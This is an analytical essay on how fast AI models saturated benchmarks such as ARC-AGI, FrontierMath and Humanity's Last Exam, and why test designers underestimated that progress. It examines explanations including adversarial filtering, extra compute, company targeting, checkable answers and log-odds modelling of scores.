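The harness also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with OpenAI's own harness and 51% with CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, so CORE-Agent wasn't simply a bad harness. Each model worked better with some harnesses than with others, and a leaderboard with one score per model would have hidden this.

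To study reliability, the researchers ran five agents five more times each and asked them how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was only 32%, and it identified their failures no better than chance. More accurate agents were also more consistent. Consistency will soon saturate as well, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Agents have more room to improve on cost and on judging their own performance.

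A second set of 19 tasks tested generalisation to other fields, mainly engineering and physics. Two of the 12 agent setups solved all of them, and the worst solved 84%. These scores rule out a collapse in performance outside the original fields, but 19 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate drop.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the agents were useful to people. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 other papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without any AI. They took about 2.1 times as long without AI. Five of the 25 unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit, so the real difference may be larger. The participants had co-written the study and knew when they had help, which could have affected how hard they worked. The agent did essentially all the work in 19 of the 25 attempts that used one.

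## What the cases have in common, and why designers underestimated progress

Fast progress surprised designers and forecasters more often than slow progress did. The table lists the main cases in order of release.

| Test | Released | Expectation and its form | First top score | Months to 50% | Months to about 90%, or latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | Claim about method: bigger language models alone won't solve it | 20% | 60 | 61 |
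| SWE-bench, later Verified | Oct 2023 | Vague: useful "in the long term" | 2% | 13 | 81% at 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | Vague: useful for models well beyond GPT-4 | 39% | 6 | 24 |
| SimpleBench | Oct 2024 | None; people beat the best models | 42% | under 18 | just under 80% at about 18 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 | Nov 2024 | Implied by the low first score | under 2% | 16 | 19 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | Dated: could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025 | 8% | 6 | 74% at 22 |
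| ZeroBench | Feb 2025 | Vague: relevant for longer than other visual tests | 0% | not by 12 | about 10% at 12 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | Claim about method: log-linear scaling isn't enough | 3% | 9 | 85% within 12 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Dated, by a contributor: two to three years from September 2025 | 6% | 11 | 11 |
| Remote Labor Index | Oct 2025 | Vague: things "could look very different in five years" | 2.5% | not by 13 | 41% at 13 |
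| METR's expanded suite | Jan 2026 | None | over 80% | under 1 | "nearly saturated" within 1 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | AI would need many more moves than people | 0.5% | 5 | 5 |
| MirrorCode | June 2026 | Vague: meant to be very hard | 56% | 0 | 56% at release |

Some rows combine scores measured under different conditions. The later SWE-bench scores are from the Verified edition, and the final FrontierMath scores are from the corrected problems. The later scores on Humanity's Last Exam used tools, and the first one above 50% left out questions with images. The five-month figure for ARC-AGI-3 holds only with the more favourable harness.

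The first scores were a poor guide to how long the benchmarks lasted. ARC-AGI-3 lasted five months after models first scored 0.5% on it, while models still haven't mastered Humanity's Last Exam 22 months after first scoring 8%.

### Jumps in ability that came after the design

Three tests in the table came out well before the first reasoning model, so their designers could not have tested one. Reasoning models made an enormous difference on ARC-AGI-1 and a smaller one on GPQA, which stayed useful for another year. Progress on SWE-bench also required a better harness.

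Every other test came out after September 2024. Epoch ran o1-preview on FrontierMath before announcing it, the ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-2 around the failures of reasoning models, and Tier 4's contributors wrote problems to defeat o4-mini. These designers knew about the method but had seen only early versions of it, which can be misleading, as o1-preview was on ARC-AGI-1.

On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham gave a broader version of this explanation, counting three jumps in ability. Around the time of GPT-4, models became able to do the easier tests of language and question answering. Reasoning models then mastered some of the mathematics tests. Most recently, coding agents were "starting to just work", which put tasks within reach that designers had thought were hard. He found it understandable that people felt "a little shell-shocked". Designers can't build a test around a method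 that doesn't exist yet, but after three jumps in about three years, they should expect another while their test is in use.

Among the tests that models have saturated, the later ones lasted less time. They should have lasted longer if designers had underestimated progress mainly because they didn't know about reasoning models. The comparison is biased because it leaves out Humanity's Last Exam, ZeroBench and the Remote Labor Index, which are also recent and whose eventual lifetimes are unknown. But it doesn't suggest that designers solved the problem once they knew about reasoning models.

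### Judging machine difficulty by human difficulty

FrontierMath's designers sorted problems into four tiers by how much education and time a person would need. A specialist may need hours for some problems and weeks for others, but models saturated all four tiers in the same month.

Even the easier tiers are very hard for people. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy, describes a competition at MIT where about 40 exceptional undergraduates and experts worked in teams on 23 problems from Tiers 1 to 3. The average team solved 19%, and all the teams together solved 35%. By April 2025, o4-mini was solving around 20% of the full set, so the test still looked about 80% unsolved. Yet a publicly available model seems to have matched strong human teams within about five months of FrontierMath's launch, though the comparison is rough because the problems were not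 the same.

Designers likely underestimated progress partly because models often have a breadth of knowledge that few people have. In the sample problem about a polynomial of degree 19, almost all the difficulty lies in knowing which polynomials split. A mathematician from another field might need days to find that result, but a model may have learned it in training.

The same assumption later led Elliot Glazer to expect too much. Someone who can solve research problems can usually solve problems written for schoolchildren, so when o3 scored 25%, he expected it to do brilliantly at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But o3-mini, the closest publicly available model, failed the problem about the jumping grasshopper. A contributor to FrontierMath, commenting under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, called that problem easy and "very standard", and had written training material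 on the method it requires. They concluded that it is hard to predict which problems a model will solve, even when a familiar technique is enough.

The designers of ARC-AGI and SimpleBench made nearly the opposite assumption. They picked tasks that ordinary people find easy and models found hard, and models caught up on those too. Whether people found a task easy or hard was therefore a poor guide to how long it would challenge models. Burnham gave an older example, the Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to. In "the cup wouldn't fit in the box because it was too big", "it" must refer to the cup. Working this out seems to require knowledge of the world, and one list of five signs that AGI had arrived included a good score on such questions. Models achieved that long before anyone agreed that they were AGI, though Burnham thinks the result did show that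 they had become much better at using language.

How hard a task is for people is still some guide to how hard it is for models. Among METR's software tasks, those that take people longer are also harder for models, at least above half an hour. But on the Remote Labor Index, which covers many kinds of work, long projects were no harder for models than short ones. A designer can reasonably use human time to rank similar tasks, but it is much less useful for comparing different kinds of work.

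### Filtering against current models

Adversarial filtering makes a test look harder than it is, even for the model used as the filter. Suppose a model always solves 40 of 100 candidate questions, never solves another 40, and gets the remaining 20 right half the time. A designer runs the model once and removes every question it answers correctly. About 50 questions are left, and its score on them is zero. If the designer runs the same model again, it will solve about five of the 50, so its score will rise to 10% even though the model hasn't improved.

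Filtering out the problems that one company's model can solve also removes many that other companies' models can solve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that, as of October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once, 140 of them in at least two separate groups of runs. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that had not been solved in any other group. A designer who sees several current models fail may therefore learn little about the following year's models.

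Filtering explains the low first scores better than it explains how fast scores rose afterwards. Designers filtered the questions for Tier 4, Humanity's Last Exam and ZeroBench, but Tier 4 lasted eleven months, while scores on the other two have been among the slowest to rise in the table. GPQA's designers filtered questions by how well people answered them, and their test lasted two years.

### More computing, better tools and unreleased models

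Designers measure the first score with the models and software available at the time, but later results often come from much more generous conditions. Such conditions raised the scores of o3-mini on FrontierMath, Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 by roughly 20 points or more.

But cheaper systems tend to catch up. On FrontierMath, o4-mini came close to the o3 preview's score four months later. On ARC-AGI-2, an offline competition entry passed Deep Think's score by the end of the same year. In both cases, extra computing produced the result four months to a year earlier. That is a large part of the life of a test that lasts eleven months, but it is too little to explain an expectation that was wrong by several years.

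Designers also can't test models that companies haven't released. The First Proof team began with ten lemmas, small theorems that its members had proved but not yet published. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models proved two of them in the team's own trials. Amateurs and professionals who combined several models proved one more. In attempts posted later, OpenAI's system appeared to have proved five and Google's six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. Together, the companies at least partly solved eight of the ten.

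Nobody outside the companies could tell whether better models, better software or help from mathematicians had made the difference. Google said no human had intervened. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who wasn't part of the First Proof team, said "the performance was higher than I expected". For the second round, the team required companies to hand over their systems so that it could run them itself. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten new problems basically right. A team that judges difficulty by public models, as First Proof first did, may already be a generation behind when its test comes out.

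### Companies aiming at famous tests

ARC-AGI-1 supports this explanation best. Scores rose slowly while few people worked on it, then jumped within six months of the launch of a large prize. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on ARC puzzles.

An AI company can prepare for a hidden test without seeing it. Burnham pointed out that a company might buy practice tasks that happen to closely resemble a secret benchmark, because "it's hard to be that original". This would be consistent with Akhtar and colleagues' finding that private tests were about as saturated as public ones.

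If targeting were the main cause, each company's models should do well on the tests it cares about and much less well elsewhere. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) examined something close to this by giving each of 179 models a single number for general ability and checking how well those numbers accounted for 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. On the benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the numbers explained 81% of the variation on average. Fitting the numbers to the same scores favours the method, but the result still leaves fairly little variation for specialisation to explain. They did find some specialisation, with Claude models beating their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and often falling short on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models showed the reverse.

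General ability doesn't explain everything, though. In OpenAI's results from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of Tier 4 but only 57% of Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Claude Fable 5 scored ten points lower than Astra on Tier 4 but almost seven points higher on Humanity's Last Exam.

Anthropic's Fable 5 was the first model to pass 80% on FrontierMath, although Anthropic had no access to the problems. This is the strongest evidence from FrontierMath against targeting as the main cause. Targeting probably explains more about when companies made progress on a test than about whether they could.

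### Answers that a computer can check

Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI could "reliably" automate any kind of task if the model's training data covered the subject well enough and the task gave a signal that showed whether an attempt had succeeded.

Designers like automatic grading because it is cheap and its results are hard to dispute. But it also makes training models on similar tasks cheap, so designers unintentionally chose the kind of work on which models were about to improve fastest. Models have saturated GPQA, FrontierMath and all three editions of ARC-AGI, which have answers or goals that a computer can check. The Remote Labor Index requires human judges, and its top score is still 41%.

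There are exceptions on both sides. Models nearly saturated GDPval even though people grade it, but did poorly on ZeroBench and FrontierMath Erdős, whose answers a computer can check.

The two conditions together explain the exceptions better than checkable answers alone. GDPval's tasks mostly require written documents, which make up a large part of any model's training data. ZeroBench depends on visual reasoning, where Burnham thinks models are behind but improving quickly. With the Erdős conjectures, a grader can only reinforce successes, so a model learns little about problems it never solves.

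This explanation covers more of the table than any of the others, but it is also the easiest to adjust after the fact. Whether models do well or badly on a test, one can always attribute the result to how well their training covered the subject. It would be more convincing if someone measured the coverage first and then predicted the scores. The ARC Prize team could have done this with its next test, ARC-AGI-3, whose games use only basic concepts and have clear winning conditions, and so seem close to meeting both requirements. But in the same report the team expected the format to require "entirely novel ideas", and models mastered it within eight months.

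### What a score near zero says about the time left

The remaining explanation concerns how people read the scores. A test on which every model scores 2% looks as if it will last for years. To see why this is a mistake, it helps to convert scores into log-odds. If a model solves a share *p* of the problems, these are the natural logarithm of its odds of success:

*L* = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2.

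Ho and colleagues use a version of the Rasch model with an added slope *α*, where *C* is a model's ability and *D* is the test's difficulty:

*L* = *α*(*C* − *D*)

If ability grows at a steady rate, the log-odds of solving a task go up by the same amount every month, but the score follows an S-shaped curve. It hardly moves at first, climbs steeply through the middle and flattens out near the top. The climb is steeper when the tasks are similar in difficulty, because a model that can do one can soon do nearly all of them.

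On FrontierMath Tier 4, o4-mini solved 3 of 48 problems in July 2025, which gives log-odds of ln(3/45), or −2.7. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 in September 2026, which gives ln(40/1), or 3.7. The log-odds rose by 6.4 in 14 months, or 0.46 a month. This rate is sensitive to single problems at both ends. If Astra had missed one more, it would have been 0.41 a month.

The problem set also changed in between. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, o4-mini's three correct answers were about 10% of the sound ones, which raises its log-odds to −2.2 and lowers the rate to 0.42 a month. The result for Google's AI co-mathematician supports that assumption. It scored 48% on the original problems, which would mean it solved 77% of the sound ones, and Digital Applied, using a secondary leaderboard, gives its score on the corrected set as 75.6%. The assumption fits GPT-5.5 less well, predicting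 a rise from about 35% to 57% when the model actually reached 72.5%. But each of those scores has a margin of error of at least several points.

The correction changes the shape of the rise more than its overall speed. The original scores appear to leap from 38% to 88% between March and June 2026. As a share of the sound problems, the scores are roughly 10%, 50%, 60%, 88% and 98% between July 2025 and September 2026. That rise is still fast, but it is close to steady progress along an S-shaped curve.

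If the best model scores zero on a new test of 48 problems, its true success rate could still be as high as 6%, since a model that good would fail all 48 about one time in 20. The rate could also be 0.1% or less, and the designers can't tell which from the score. If the log-odds of success rise by 0.42 a month, a model starting from 6% needs about 12 months to reach 90%, and one starting from 0.1% needs about 22.

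Designers also can't tell from a launch score how fast scores will rise, and this matters even more. On Humanity's Last Exam, the log-odds of the top score have risen by about 0.16 a month since launch. The rate was about 0.25 on the Remote Labor Index and 1.1 on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, though the ARC-AGI-3 comparison is loose because its score measures efficiency. Going from 1% to 90% would take three and a half years at the slowest of these rates and six months at the fastest.

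A score stuck near zero can also hide progress that has already happened. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place each question on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1 and look for gaps. If a test has no questions between 0.3 and 0.6, a model can improve greatly within that range without its score changing, and repeating the test won't reveal the improvement. They prove that the widest gap limits which improvements a test is guaranteed to detect. A test on which every model scores near zero is an extreme case, because all its questions are harder than the level at which models are improving.

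Sun and colleagues found large gaps in many of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined. They propose filling the gaps with rewritten questions. Adding three such questions to a benchmark shrank its three largest gaps by a total of 21% to 39%. By the same logic, a designer who adds some easier problems to a very hard test can see models improving before they can solve the hard ones.

Statistical estimates of difficulty have the same problem. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still far beyond the best models. They warned that the estimate was probably too pessimistic about the models, because nearly all the scores on new tests came from the flat part of the curve. Six months later, Fable 5 solved 88% of Tier 4.

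*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that equal steps in log-odds needn't be equal steps in ability, any more than equal steps in a percentage score are. The rate of 0.46 a month describes progress on Tier 4 and doesn't mean that AI became better at mathematics in general by a fixed amount each month.

### Did designers really underestimate progress?

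There is a strong case that it is unfair to say designers underestimated progress. Most never said how long their tests would last, and a low first score isn't a prediction. Humanity's Last Exam is the only test in the table whose designers gave a dated forecast at launch, and that forecast was slightly too high for the full exam without tools.

Several well-known statements were also narrower than people remember. Gowers made no forecast in his remark on FrontierMath, Tao spoke only of the "near term", and Chollet's claim was about scaling alone.

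Some of the score increases were also partly artificial. Corrections produced much of FrontierMath's jump in June 2026, leaked fixes may have added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified, and ARC-AGI-3 is saturated with only one of its two harnesses.

The first part of this defence holds for GPQA and SWE-bench. Their designers' statements were too vague to be called wrong, so the benchmarks' short lives don't count as failed predictions.

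Accounting for faulty problems makes the FrontierMath designers' expectations look worse. Errors held the scores down for a year and a half, so the test appeared to last longer than its sound problems did. In October 2025, the best single run on Tiers 1 to 3 solved 29% of the problems, but only about 57% of the problems were sound. If none of the faulty ones could earn credit, that run solved 51% of the sound ones, so models had passed the halfway mark after 11 months instead of 16. Together, models had by then solved 57% of all the problems at least once, though some of those solutions were probably to faulty problems whose answers a model could match anyway. Even so, models may have been close to solving everything that could be solved when Epoch was asking why so much remained out of reach.

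Special harnesses and contamination don't account for most of the measured progress. Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and most of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came from better models.

The best evidence of underestimation comes from people who made predictions or later described their surprise. Epoch's team expected the first models after FrontierMath's launch to do much worse than they did. Knoop thought ARC-AGI-1 would take years, and Naskręcki expected Tier 4 to last at least two. The ARC Prize Foundation expected AI to play its games inefficiently, and Adamczewski found that models could already do many of the tasks he had written for MirrorCode. However, the forecast for Humanity's Last Exam did not underestimate progress, and the Epoch reviewer expected a higher score on FrontierMath in 2025 than models achieved.

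Designers underestimated progress five times and overestimated it twice. That is weak evidence by itself, since if both errors were equally likely, at least five of the seven would be underestimates almost a quarter of the time. The sizes of the errors are stronger evidence. The two overestimates were off by roughly ten points, and the one about FrontierMath looks more accurate once the faulty problems are removed. Among the underestimates, Knoop said years and it took six months, while Naskręcki expected at least 24 months and it took nine.
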